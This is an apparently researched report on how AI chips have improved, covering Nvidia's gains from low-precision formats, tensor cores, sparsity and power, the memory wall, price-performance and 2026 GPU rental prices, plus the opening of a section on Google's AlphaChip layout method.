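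A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so the choice of values matters. In *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), a talk in Singapore, Dally explained two methods that Nvidia uses. The first gives every block of 16 numbers its own 8-bit scale factor, which scales the available values to fit that block and adds half a bit of storage per number. The second clips outliers. Suppose the weights of a network (the numbers it learns in training) lie between −0.8 and 0.8, but most are close to zero. Sixteen evenly spaced values would then be 0.11 apart. If the chip treats everything beyond ±0.2 as ±0.2, the gap shrinks to 0.03, which makes the few outliers less accurate but the other weights more accurate. Dally puts the gain from clipping at almost two bits of precision.

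Nvidia claims that during inference, when a trained model answers queries, its 4-bit format often comes within about 1% of 8-bit accuracy. Training is more sensitive to rounding errors, and Epoch AI noted in 2023 that developers often trained models in a more precise format than the fastest one their chips offered.

Dally's factor of 16 assumes that halving the number of bits cuts the resources needed per operation to a quarter, which is true of the multiplier but not of the whole chip. The H100's matrix units perform 990 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 1,980 trillion with 8-bit numbers, only twice as many. This is probably because the wires and registers that feed the multipliers carry a fixed number of bits per clock cycle, so they can deliver only twice as many numbers when each has half the bits.

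### One instruction for a whole matrix

Before a GPU does any arithmetic, it spends energy fetching the instruction, decoding it and collecting the numbers. Dally puts this overhead at 30 picojoules on a 45-nanometre process, while multiplying two 16-bit numbers and adding the result to a third takes 1.5 picojoules. A chip that does only one such operation per instruction therefore spends 95% of this energy on overhead.

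Nvidia solved this by making each instruction do more work. Around 2015 it added an instruction for four multiplications and four additions. In 2017 its V100 chip added one that multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices and adds the result to a third. The 64 multiplications and 64 additions use 110 picojoules, but the overhead is still 30 picojoules. Energy per operation therefore drops from 15.8 picojoules to 1.1, about 14-fold, which is close to Dally's factor of 12.5. Nvidia calls the circuits that carry out these matrix instructions tensor cores.

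This works because neural networks consist largely of matrix multiplications. A program that jumps between unrelated calculations can't make full use of a matrix instruction. The chip can still be programmed to run many different networks, since they use the same basic operation. Dally considers this flexibility essential because researchers keep changing their model designs. A chip hard-wired for one way of processing text could become much less useful when a new model arrived.

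### Skipping the smallest weights

Many weights in a trained network are so close to zero that removing them barely changes the output. Dally and his colleague Song Han reported this in 2015, but Dally then spent four or five years looking for hardware that could take advantage of it. The remaining weights lie in irregular positions, and the overhead of the circuits that track them can exceed the savings from skipping multiplications. One of Nvidia's research chips, SCNN, failed partly for this reason.

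Structured sparsity puts the zeros in a regular pattern. In every group of four weights, developers set at least two to zero, usually the smallest, and then retrain the network so that the others compensate. The chip stores only the remaining two weights and their positions, which it uses to select the matching inputs, so it does half as many multiplications. Nvidia's GPUs have had this feature since the A100 in 2020.

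A model gets the benefit only if its developers prune it in this way. The "sparse" speeds in advertisements are therefore often twice what an ordinary model could reach even in theory, and comparisons should use the "dense" speeds. The two are easy to confuse. Before Rubin's release, SemiAnalysis described the chip's 50 quadrillion operations per second as a dense speed, but Nvidia's *Vera Rubin* datasheet (2026) marks it as sparse and gives 35 quadrillion for dense 4-bit training.

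### More silicon and more power

Dally's 2026 talk extends the record to a 5,000-fold gain over 12 years. He now credits number formats with a factor of 32, manufacturing with 3 and sparsity with 2, which leaves about 13 for instructions and another 2 for doubling the number of dies. Blackwell has two full-size dies that Nvidia counts as one GPU, which Dally admitted was cheating "a little bit".

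Neither of his lists includes electrical power. The K20X used up to 235 watts, the H100 uses 700 and Blackwell 1,200, according to *AI Data Center Infrastructure* (2026), a chart book from the bank MUFG. A chip that can draw three times as much power can run about three times as many circuits at the same efficiency.

The specifications allow a different split of the original 1,000-fold gain. The right-hand column below counts each halving of the bits as a doubling of speed, as on the H100, and attributes the rest of the 30-fold gap between 32-bit and 8-bit arithmetic to matrix instructions. For manufacturing, it uses Dally's factor, which he bases on speed per watt. The last row is the rest of the 17-fold gain in FP32.

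| Source of the gain, K20X to H100 | Dally's split | Split from the specifications |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller number formats | 16× | 4× |
| Matrix instructions | 12.5× | 7.5× |
| Sparsity | 2× | 2× |
| Manufacturing | 2.5× | 2.5× |
| Higher power limit | – | 3× |
| Larger dies and other design changes | – | 2.3× |
| Total | 1,000× | about 1,000× |

The right-hand column is also rough, because the causes interact. For instance, matrix units would be less useful if smaller formats didn't let more of them fit on the chip. Even so, Dally's list probably attributes to formats and instructions some gains that came from higher power and larger dies. His main conclusion still holds, since manufacturing is a small factor in both columns.

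### From the H100 to Rubin

The same effects explain most of Nvidia's progress since 2022. In the table below, the figures for Blackwell and the faster Blackwell Ultra come from Nvidia's *Inside NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra* (2025), those for Rubin from its datasheet, and the H100's FP16 figure from Epoch AI. Speeds are in quadrillions (10¹⁵) of operations per second.

| | H100 | Blackwell | Blackwell Ultra | Rubin |
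|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute dies | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Maximum power (watts) | 700 | 1,200 | 1,400 | 1,800–2,300 |
| FP16, dense | 1.0 | – | – | 4 |
| FP8, dense | 2 | 5 | 5 | 17.5 |
| FP4, dense | none | 10 | 15 | 35 |
| Highest advertised speed, sparse | 4 | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 80 | 192 | 288 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 3.35 | 8 | 8 | 22 |

Rubin's power use is given as a range because the datasheet assumes 1,800 watts per GPU for one system, while MUFG lists 2,300. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* describes a 500-watt increase to 2,300 watts to raise clock speeds and memory bandwidth. The datasheet is also preliminary, and Nvidia's product page for the Vera Rubin NVL72 lists a bandwidth of only 19.2 terabytes per second.

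Dividing these figures gives very different growth rates:

| Measure | H100 to Blackwell | Blackwell to Rubin | H100 to Rubin | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-precision dense speed, per package | 5× | 3.5× | 17.5× | 1.0 year |
| FP8 per package | 2.5× | 3.5× | 8.8× | 1.3 years |
| FP8 per die | 1.25× | 3.5× | 4.4× | 1.9 years |
| FP8 per watt | 1.5× | 1.8–2.3× | 2.7–3.4× | 2.3–2.8 years |
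| FP16 per package | – | – | 4× | 2.0 years |
| FP16 per die | – | – | 2× | 4 years |
| FP16 per watt | – | – | 1.2–1.6× | 6–13 years |

The gain from the H100 to Blackwell came mostly from lower-precision arithmetic and more silicon. Of the fivefold gain, 4-bit arithmetic contributed a factor of two and the second die another factor of two, leaving a factor of 1.25. Nvidia claimed at the Hot Chips conference (2025) that Blackwell Ultra performs four times as many operations per unit of chip area as the H100 generation. That figure fits only if Nvidia compares 4-bit operations on Blackwell Ultra with 8-bit operations on the H100 generation. In FP8, each Blackwell Ultra die is 25% faster than an H100.

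Rubin is a bigger improvement in design. It has the same number of compute dies as Blackwell and 1.6 times as many transistors, but 3.5 times the dense speed in both FP8 and FP4. Some of the speedup comes from higher power. According to SemiAnalysis, Nvidia also moved the input and output circuits to two separate small dies, which freed space for arithmetic on the large ones. Growth per compute die slightly overstates Rubin's improvement because it leaves out the silicon in these small dies.

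Comparing chips in a fixed number format can also mislead, because designers decide how much of the chip each format gets. Rubin is 8.8 times as fast as the H100 in FP8 but only four times as fast in FP16. In FP32 without matrix units, it is 1.9 times as fast, but it has two dies, so each die is slightly slower than an H100. Nvidia could presumably have built a chip with much faster FP32 arithmetic, but few AI developers would have bought it. Epoch AI's FP32 trend was a good measure of general progress until about 2022 but would now understate progress in the arithmetic that AI models use.

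### The memory wall

All these speeds are peaks, which a chip reaches only if data arrives fast enough. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip's main memory can deliver per second. According to Epoch AI, the bandwidth and capacity of AI chips' main memory each doubled about every four years between 2010 and 2023. At that rate, bandwidth grows about fivefold in a decade, compared with 20-fold for FP32 speed and 1,000-fold for speed by Nvidia's measure. Engineers call this gap between computing speed and memory bandwidth the memory wall.

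Memory bandwidth matters most when a language model writes text. The model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and in the simplest case the chip has to read every weight from memory for each token, using it for just one multiplication and one addition. An H100 can read 3.35 trillion 8-bit weights per second and perform 2,000 trillion operations per second, or about 600 per weight. Since each weight needs only two, the chip runs at 0.3% of its peak. At this reading speed, a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights could write at most 48 tokens per second for a single user, however fast the arithmetic became.

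Operators get around this by serving many users at once, so that the chip can use each weight for all of them before reading the next. In this example, serving around 300 users at once would keep the H100's arithmetic units busy. But the chip must also read a separate record of each user's conversation for every new token, and larger groups make everyone wait longer. Keeping the arithmetic units busy is much easier when processing a user's prompt, because the chip can work on all the prompt's tokens at once and reuse each weight thousands of times.

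Smaller number formats also help here, because memory can deliver more numbers per second if each has fewer bits. Rubin performs about 1,600 operations for every byte it reads, compared with 600 for the H100. But a byte holds nearly two of Rubin's 4-bit numbers, even with their scale factors, so Rubin performs only about 900 operations per number. The memory wall has therefore grown by half since 2022, far less than the increase in operations per byte.

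Memory has also improved faster than Epoch AI's older trend. From the H100 to Rubin, bandwidth rose 6.6-fold (5.7-fold by the figure on Nvidia's product page), doubling about every year and a half. Capacity rose 3.6-fold, doubling every 2.2 years. Rubin's new type of high-bandwidth memory, HBM4, has twice as many data connections as its predecessor, so part of the improvement, like that from the second die, comes from putting more hardware in the package.

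Epoch AI estimates that AI training typically reaches 20–70% of a chip's peak speed, depending on the model and on how developers divide the work between chips. Software can change this share considerably. Dally reported that Nvidia's engineers made the same H100 chip 2.5 to 3 times as fast on a set of standard benchmarks within six months by improving only the code. A new chip's advantage in its first tests may therefore be a poor guide to its eventual speed.

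Performance can also improve by more than peak arithmetic speed does. At Hot Chips 2026, Nvidia claimed that Rubin systems produce 10 to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as Blackwell Ultra systems on long tasks with AI agents, according to the hardware news site ServeTheHome. Peak 4-bit speed per watt rose only 1.4- to 1.8-fold between the two. If the claim is accurate, most of the difference must come from memory, software and communication between chips. But Nvidia chose the comparison, and the advantage is largest when each user gets very fast responses, which older systems are bad at delivering.

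### Energy efficiency of AI chips

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of two years for the energy efficiency of leading GPUs and TPUs. Epoch AI's 2023 study found slower growth in FP32 efficiency, at 26% a year, or a doubling every 3.0 years. This is close to the 2.7 years that Ho and colleagues reported for GPUs.

Rubin's specifications allow a rough check of whether efficiency has kept growing by 40% a year. At that rate, peak speed per watt would have improved 3.8-fold in the four years since the H100. In FP16, Rubin achieves only 1.2 to 1.6 times the H100's peak speed per watt. That makes it about as efficient as Meta's MTIA, which Epoch AI listed in 2024 as the most efficient AI chip in that format. In FP8, the gain is 2.7- to 3.4-fold, slightly below the trend. Comparing Rubin in FP4 with the H100 in FP8 gives a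 gain of 5.3- to 6.8-fold, well above the trend.

For Nvidia's chips, the 40% trend has held only with the help of lower-precision number formats. The FP16 result may be too pessimistic, because this calculation divides peak speed by maximum power, and a chip may use less than the maximum when it runs 16-bit arithmetic. But that can't fully explain the difference between formats, which is too large.

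### Which gains can continue

Further improvements to matrix instructions would save little energy. Dally put their remaining overhead at about 11% of the energy used for the arithmetic, so eliminating it would make the arithmetic only about 1.11 times as efficient.

Number formats are also close to their limit. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and only two more are possible before a number has a single bit. If each doubled the speed, chips would become four times faster, but a 2-bit number has only four possible values, and it is far from clear that large models would still work well. Dally is more optimistic and expects formats to go "quite a bit less than four bits". He points out that some codes can store a number in less than one bit on average. Such codes would save memory and bandwidth, but the chip would probably have to unpack the numbers before multiplying them. Dally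 has an interest in Nvidia's future products looking good, but he conceded that the next step would be harder than earlier ones.

Sparsity could plausibly double speed once more, if developers kept one weight in every four instead of two in every four. Chips could also skip zeros in the data that passes through the network, a goal Dally has named. These zeros change with every input, so developers can't arrange them in advance.

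Even if all of these succeeded fully, the remaining gain would be 1.11 × 4 × 2, or about ninefold. That is just over three doublings, enough to sustain Huang's law for about three years. Manufacturing can keep improving for longer, but TSMC's recent nodes cut power by only 25–30% each. Nvidia can also keep adding dies and watts as long as its customers will pay for them.

Better circuits for moving and storing data are harder to assess. An experimental AI chip that Nvidia built on a 5-nanometre process reached 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt in 4-bit arithmetic when half of the inputs were zero. Rubin, built on a newer process, reaches 15 to 19 trillion. But the experimental chip is tiny, and it reached this figure at 0.46 volts, the bottom of its range. If it ran at its lowest clock speed, 152 megahertz, at that voltage, an area of silicon as large as Rubin's two compute dies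 would perform about 3 quadrillion operations per second. A buyer could have much better efficiency today, but would need more than ten times as much silicon to match Rubin's speed.

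## How much AI computing a dollar buys

Most buyers of AI chips care most about price-performance, or speed per inflation-adjusted dollar. If a company's hardware budget stays the same, the computing power it can buy each year grows at the same rate as price-performance.

Published estimates of the doubling time for price-performance range from 1.5 to 4.4 years. The longest record covers ordinary processors. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, calculated in 2019 that their price-performance had doubled every 2.3 years since 1940. For GPUs, it found a doubling time of 4.4 years in 32-bit arithmetic and 1.8 years in 16-bit arithmetic with a combined multiply-and-add instruction, but the 16-bit estimate relied on only nine data points.

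Epoch AI collected these figures in a 2022 study and added its own estimate from a much larger sample, 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. The price-performance of these GPUs doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years. The 26 GPUs in the sample that AI researchers had used improved slightly faster, but the interval for this small group was 1.54 to 3.13 years, so the difference could be chance. Epoch AI suspected that AI labs had spent more on better GPUs over time, which would make the trend look faster than the underlying improvement in technology.

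Epoch AI repeated the exercise in 2023 with 33 AI chips and found a doubling time of 2.1 years. For chips that customers could only rent, such as Google's TPUs, it estimated a price from the hourly rate, assuming that the cloud company kept a 40% profit margin. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) reported a slower rate for leading data-center GPUs, using prices that included each GPU's share of an eight-GPU server.

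Epoch AI now publishes two growth rates for the amount of AI computing a dollar buys. Its *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, gives 49% a year since 2023. *What you need to know about AI chips*, from the same month, gives a doubling about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or about 32% a year.

| Estimate | Sample | Period | Measure of speed | Doubling time | Growth per year |
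|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2019 | Processors | Since 1940 | Operations per second | 2.3 years | 35% |
| AI Impacts, 2019 | GPUs | Up to 2019 | 32-bit | 4.4 years | 17% |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs | 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 2.5 years | 33% |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 57 GPUs, the best value in each month | 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 3.0 years | 26% |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 26 GPUs used for AI | 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 2.1 years | 40% |
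| Epoch AI, 2023 | 33 AI chips | 2010–2023 | 32-bit | 2.1 years | 39% |
| Rahman, 2024 | Leading data-center GPUs | Up to 2024 | Peak speed | 2.6 years | 30% |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Successive AI chips | Since the early 2010s | Peak speed | 2.5 years | 32% |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 24 AI chips, weighted by sales | 2023–2025 | Bit-operations | 1.7 years | 49% |

Most of the GPU and AI chip estimates fall between 2.1 and 3.0 years, slightly slower than the two-year rule. Only the 2026 figure in the table is faster.

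### Weighting chips by their sales

The earlier Epoch AI studies gave every chip equal weight, whether it sold in the thousands or the millions. In August 2026, Venkat Somala of Epoch AI published a series that instead measures what the average dollar bought. For each quarter since 2023, it uses the formula

price-performance = Σ (performance × units sold) / Σ (price × units sold),

where the sums run over 24 types of AI chip and prices are in constant 2025 dollars.

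Performance here means a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, measured in bit-operations per second. The H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 1.6 × 10¹⁶ bit-operations per second. At its 2025 price of $26,000, the H100 provides about 6.1 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second per dollar. Multiplying by the number of bits removes most of the advantage of shorter numbers. For example, a chip that runs 4-bit arithmetic exactly twice as fast as 8-bit arithmetic gets the same score in both formats.

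The averages below are calculated from Epoch AI's quarterly figures on spending and price-performance for the main chips. They are relative to an H100 at its 2025 price.

| Quarter | Spending (billions of 2025 dollars) | Share spent on Blackwell chips | Average price-performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 3.8 | 0% | 0.92 |
| Q2 2023 | 7.7 | 0% | 0.87 |
| Q4 2023 | 15.5 | 0% | 0.90 |
| Q2 2024 | 26.9 | 0% | 0.98 |
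| Q4 2024 | 38.5 | 20% | 1.29 |
| Q2 2025 | 42.9 | 60% | 1.96 |
| Q4 2025 | 60.1 | 79% | 2.32 |

Price-performance grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips (the GB200 and the faster GB300). Most of the growth came from buyers changing chips, because individual chips hardly became better value while they were on sale. The H100's price-performance improved by about 25% in almost three years, and only because its price fell from $30,000 to $26,000 while other prices rose.

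The 49% a year comes from an exponential trend that Epoch AI fitted to all 12 quarters, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Doubling every two years equals 41% a year, which is within that interval, so three years of data can't show that the price-performance of AI chips has doubled faster than that. The result also depends on the starting point. From the first quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025, average price-performance rose 2.5-fold, or 40% a year. Starting one quarter later gives 48% a year.

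Trade policy also affected the average. Nvidia designed the H20, a slower chip for China, to comply with US export rules, and it delivered only about a third as much performance per dollar as the H100. The H20 accounted for about a tenth of spending in early 2025 and had disappeared from the data by the end of the year. Average price-performance grew by 45% over that period, but would have grown by 33% without the H20.

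The series ends before Rubin, which should bring another jump in computing per dollar if its price isn't too high. By its specifications, Rubin performs 2.3 times as many bit-operations per second as the GB300, so it would be better value if it cost less than 2.3 times as much.

### From the P100 to the GB300

A comparison of two chips nine years apart avoids some of the problems of a short series. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 has roughly 200 times the performance of its P100 of 2016 and costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation, so it delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar. Doubling every two years would have produced an increase of about 23 times (2^(9/2)). Performance per dollar instead doubled every 1.7 years, the same rate as in the sales-weighted series.

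But the GB300's lead over the two-year rule comes from its 4-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's figures match the GB300's 4-bit speed of 15 quadrillion operations per second, or 6 × 10¹⁶ bit-operations per second. In 8-bit arithmetic, it reaches 5 quadrillion operations per second, or 4 × 10¹⁶ bit-operations per second. At that speed, it would be only 24 times as cost-effective as the P100, almost exactly what the two-year rule predicts.

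Ignoring the number of bits makes progress look much faster. The P100's fastest format was 16-bit, so in bit-operations, a 4-bit operation on the GB300 counts for a quarter as much as a 16-bit operation on the P100. If the two count equally, the gain in speed is 800-fold rather than 200-fold.

| How the GB300 is compared with the P100 | Speed | Speed per dollar | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
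| Operations, 4-bit against 16-bit | 800× | 145× | 1.3 years |
| Bit-operations, GB300 at 4 bits | 200× | 37× | 1.7 years |
| Bit-operations, GB300 at 8 bits | 133× | 24× | 2.0 years |

The choice of format also changes the sales-weighted trend. Repeating Epoch AI's fit with the GB300's 8-bit speed lowers growth from 49% a year to about 40%, which means doubling every two years. The lower figure is probably better for developers who still train in 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic, while 49% is closer for a company that can run its models in 4-bit arithmetic without losing much accuracy.

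A similar difference explains a puzzling figure in Epoch AI's overview, which reports that the H100 performs 17 times as much computation per dollar as the P100. A 17-fold gain in six years is a doubling every 1.5 years, much faster than the 2.5 years that the overview gives for the general trend. The H100 cost $34,000 at release, about six times the P100's $5,700, so it would have to be about 100 times as fast. It is roughly that much faster if its 8-bit operations are compared with the P100's 16-bit ones. Measured in bit-operations, it is about 50 times as fast.

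### Whose price to use

Estimates also differ because some include the chip company's profit in the cost and others don't. Nvidia, AMD and Huawei sell to outside customers, so Epoch AI uses the prices those customers pay. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centers, and for these chips Epoch AI uses what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners.

On this basis, Google's TPU v6e offers 5.9 times the price-performance of an H100, compared with 2.3 times for the GB300. A shift in spending from Nvidia's chips to Google's would therefore raise average price-performance even if neither company improved its chips. Google itself gets the TPU's full 2.5-fold advantage over the GB300, but outsiders who rent TPUs also pay Google's margin, which would erase the advantage if it raised the price 2.5-fold.

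Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spent $52 billion on chip components in 2025. Buyers spent about $196 billion on AI chips that year, according to the sales data, which also include a few Chinese chips. Components therefore cost roughly a quarter of what buyers paid, and the remaining margin covered research, software, other costs and profit. If competition forced Nvidia to cut its prices, price-performance could rise considerably without any technical progress, though each cut would bring only a one-time gain.

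Speed per dollar also depends on the type of chip. Chips for AI have historically offered less 32-bit speed per dollar than ordinary GPUs. In Epoch AI's 2023 data, the best value in 32-bit arithmetic was a gaming card, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX. Nvidia's RTX 4090, also a gaming card, offered about 10 times that speed per dollar in 4-bit arithmetic. Neither is well suited to training a large model, because thousands of chips have to exchange data quickly and gaming cards lack the fast connections for this. Buyers of data-center chips pay extra for those connections and for more memory, which speed per dollar doesn't measure.

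Correcting for inflation matters less: it raises the growth of the sales-weighted series from 45% to 49% a year. There is no price index for AI hardware, so researchers choose a substitute. Epoch AI used a producer price index for the data industry in its 2024 estimate, while Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* uses US consumer prices. That chart leaves out the cost of electricity, cooling and buildings, as do nearly all such estimates.

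### Peak speed and useful work

All these estimates use peak speed, but buyers care about how much work the hardware completes. For running language models, completed work per dollar has recently grown much faster than peak speed per dollar.

*InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026), a SemiAnalysis benchmark, measured how well different AI chips run large open models. According to a summary on the SemiWiki forum, racks of 72 connected Blackwell GPUs produced 9.7 to 65 times as many tokens per dollar as H100-generation chips, depending on how quickly each user needed a response. The GB300 provides only 2.3 times as many peak bit-operations per dollar as the H100.

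The fast connections within the rack account for much of the difference. Operators can spread a very large model over all 72 GPUs, so each one holds a small part of the weights and uses them for many users at once. Chips then spend less time waiting for memory. The benefit shrinks when each user needs extremely fast responses, because the work then stays within a group of eight GPUs. It would presumably also be smaller for a model that fits on a few chips, so the 65-fold gain isn't typical of AI computing.

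Better software adds to the gain, including on chips that customers already own. Nvidia told The Decoder that the GB300 rack ran one model, DeepSeek-R1, 2.7 times as fast as it had six months earlier, with no change in hardware. Companies tune benchmark entries carefully, so ordinary users may see a smaller speedup.

Epoch AI has started to measure this kind of progress separately with its Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by this index, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of 8-bit computing power could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. For companies that mainly run agents, price-performance based on arithmetic alone would not include that gain.

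### The rising cost of memory

While AI chips improved, the high-bandwidth memory they need became scarce. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it in large quantities. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of component spending rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. If all component costs were at the extremes of their likely ranges, the share could have been 42–62% at the start and 54–73% at the end. The logic dies, which do the arithmetic, stayed at 13–14% of component spending throughout.

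The rising share reflects the larger memory of newer chips as well as higher prices. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200. The extra memory lets the chip hold larger models and serve more users at once, but it doesn't increase the chip's bit-operations. A measure of arithmetic per dollar therefore includes the memory's cost but not its benefit.

In early 2026, however, prices spiked because demand for high-bandwidth memory had outpaced supply. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips bought around 90% of this memory in 2025, but only 12% of advanced logic dies. They can get more logic dies by outbidding phone and computer makers for existing factory capacity, but they already use nearly all of the memory supply, so they have to wait for new factories to get more. Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027,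 and some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines.

The effect of higher memory prices on price-performance depends on how chip companies set their own prices. Components made up about a quarter of what buyers paid in 2025, and memory made up 63% of component costs, so memory accounted for about 17% of the price. If memory doubled in price and chip companies passed on only the extra cost, chip prices would rise by 17%. With price-performance growing 49% a year, that would undo about five months of progress. If chip companies kept the same percentage margin, prices would rise by about 63%, undoing almost 15 months of progress. A severe memory shortage could therefore set price-performance back by around a year, but it wouldn't change the long-run trend unless memory kept getting more expensive.

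### Rental prices in 2026

Many AI developers rent their chips, and for them the price of computing has risen, even though one would normally expect the rent for an old chip to fall as better ones arrive. An H100 cost just under $2 an hour in January 2026 and almost $3 by August, according to data from the price tracker Silicon Data in *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. A dollar spent renting an H100 therefore bought about a third less computing in August than in January.

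Data from Ornn, another price tracker, also show an increase, but its size is unclear. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that by October H100 rents had risen by 35% since January, B200 rents by 120% and H200 rents by 160%. iXBT's *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) cites the same data but gives 54%, 111% and 143% for the same chips. Silicon Data's B200 index had risen by only about 15% by August. The trackers may cover different kinds of contract, and Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that publicized the Ornn data, invests in AI companies. Still, both trackers show higher rents, and even the six-year-old A100 cost slightly more to rent than in January.

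Posted prices at one cloud company allow a comparison between generations. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* lists what Nebius charges for an hour on one GPU, without a long contract:

| GPU | Until September 2026 | From October 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3.85 | $4.50 | 17% |
| H200 | $4.50 | $5.40 | 20% |
| B200 | $7.15 | $8.50 | 19% |
| B300 | $7.85 | $9.50 | 21% |

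At Nebius's new prices, the B300 offers renters about 1.8 times as many bit-operations per dollar as the H100. For buyers, the GB300, which uses the same type of chip, offers 2.3 times as many. In 8-bit arithmetic, the renter's advantage is only about 1.2-fold. Customers can still offset the price increase by switching chips, since moving from an H100 at September's price to a B300 at October's would get them about 50% more bit-operations per dollar.

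Rents also depend heavily on the length of the contract. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* reports that a Chinese provider offered H100s in October for 14.58 yuan (roughly $2) per GPU-hour on a five-year contract. That is less than half of what Nebius charges. At $4.50 an hour, renting an H100 for eight months costs as much as buying the chip for $26,000, although the rent also covers the server, electricity and building.

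Rents are high because demand for computing has grown faster than supply, so they aren't evidence that the technology has stopped improving. They could fall quickly if supply caught up, and H100 and B200 rents did fall by about 23% in early 2026 before they rose. Rents are therefore a poor guide to long-run hardware progress, but they determine how much computing a developer without its own chips can afford this year.

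### AI chips against the two-year rule

When compared in the same number format, AI chips have not improved faster than the two-year doubling of Moore's Law. Their speed doubles every 2.3 years in both 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, and their 32-bit speed per dollar doubles about every 2.1 years. Ordinary GPUs have improved more slowly, doubling about every 2.5 years.

The number of bit-operations a dollar buys on AI chips has doubled every 1.7 years, both since 2023 and between the P100 and the GB300. This is slightly faster than the two-year doubling of Moore's Law, but the difference depends on the GB300's 4-bit speed and is within the margin of error.

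AI chips have clearly beaten the rule if every operation counts equally, regardless of how many bits it uses. They have also beaten it in tokens per dollar on large language models, at least from the H100's generation to Blackwell. But a dollar spent renting the same chip bought less computing in October 2026 than in January.

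## Machine learning for circuit layout and optimisation

In the most established form of AI-assisted chip design, engineers decide what a circuit does and a program searches for a better way to build it. The program may move memory blocks, restructure an adder or adjust the settings of the EDA software, but it doesn't change the circuit's function. Engineers can therefore check the result with the tools they already use for human layouts. This makes it safer than having a language-model agent write the RTL, where a mistake can change what the chip does.

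The best-known example is AlphaChip, a Google program for arranging the large components of a chip. Google uses it in designing its TPUs, but researchers have argued since 2022 over whether it works better than older methods.

### How AlphaChip lays out a block

A large chip consists of dozens of blocks, such as memory controllers and compute units, and AlphaChip lays out each block separately. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues described the method in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Nature, 2021). The program starts by treating the block's netlist as a graph, with components as nodes and the wires between them as edges. The components are either macros, which are large and mostly hold memory, or standard cells, which are small logic gates. Google's test blocks had up to a few hundred macros and millions of standard cells, according to *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement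 Learning* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2020).

AlphaChip places only the macros. Positioning millions of standard cells one by one would take far too long, so other software first groups them into a few thousand clusters. The program also divides the block into a grid, which averaged about 30 rows and 30 columns in Google's tests. Even with these simplifications, there are more than 10²⁵⁰⁰ ways to arrange 1,000 clusters in 1,000 grid cells, compared with about 10³⁶⁰ possible states in the board game Go.

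The program puts down one macro at a time, starting with the largest. At each step, a neural network assigns a probability to every grid cell. A filter rules out positions where the macro would overlap another or fill a grid cell beyond 60%, and the program chooses from the rest. Once all the macros are in place, a simpler method positions the clusters of standard cells. It treats wires as springs that pull connected components together, and pushes overlapping components apart.

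Only then does the program calculate a score for the layout, called the reward:

reward = −(wire length) − λ × congestion − γ × density.

The program estimates a wire's length by drawing the smallest rectangle around all the components the wire connects and adding the rectangle's width and height. For example, a wire that links components in columns 2, 3 and 5 and rows 3, 4 and 9 spans four columns and seven rows, so its estimated length is 11. Congestion measures how crowded the wiring is in the busiest tenth of the grid, and density measures how full the grid cells are. The 2021 paper sets their weights, λ and γ, to 0.01 each.

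AlphaChip improves through reinforcement learning. It produces layouts, and a training algorithm adjusts the network so that choices that led to high scores become more likely. Training takes hundreds of thousands of layouts, and commercial software can need up to 72 hours to evaluate one, so the score is a quick substitute for the power, speed and area that engineers care about.

Google's main innovation was pre-training, or training the network on earlier blocks before it sees a new one. Mirhoseini and colleagues first trained part of the network on 10,000 layouts of five blocks to predict the score of a finished layout. They then trained the whole system for 48 hours on 20 blocks and fine-tuned it for up to six hours on each new block. Pre-training on 20 blocks produced better layouts than pre-training on two or five. On Ariane, a public processor design, the pre-trained network converged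 more than 30 hours sooner than one trained from scratch.

### The results Google reported

According to the Nature paper, AlphaChip takes under six hours to produce layouts that are "superior or comparable" to human ones in all key metrics, while human engineers need months. The evidence comes from five TPU blocks, which a production team had also laid out by hand. The table below is calculated from the paper's figures. A signal is late if it arrives after the clock cycle in which the chip needs it.

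| TPU block | Area | Power | Wire length | Latest signal (picoseconds late), human → AlphaChip | Total lateness (nanoseconds), human → AlphaChip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.1% | −4.0% | +0.3% | 136 → 84 | 48 → 23 |
| 2 | −16.3% | −12.1% | −6.1% | 75 → 59 | 98 → 170 |
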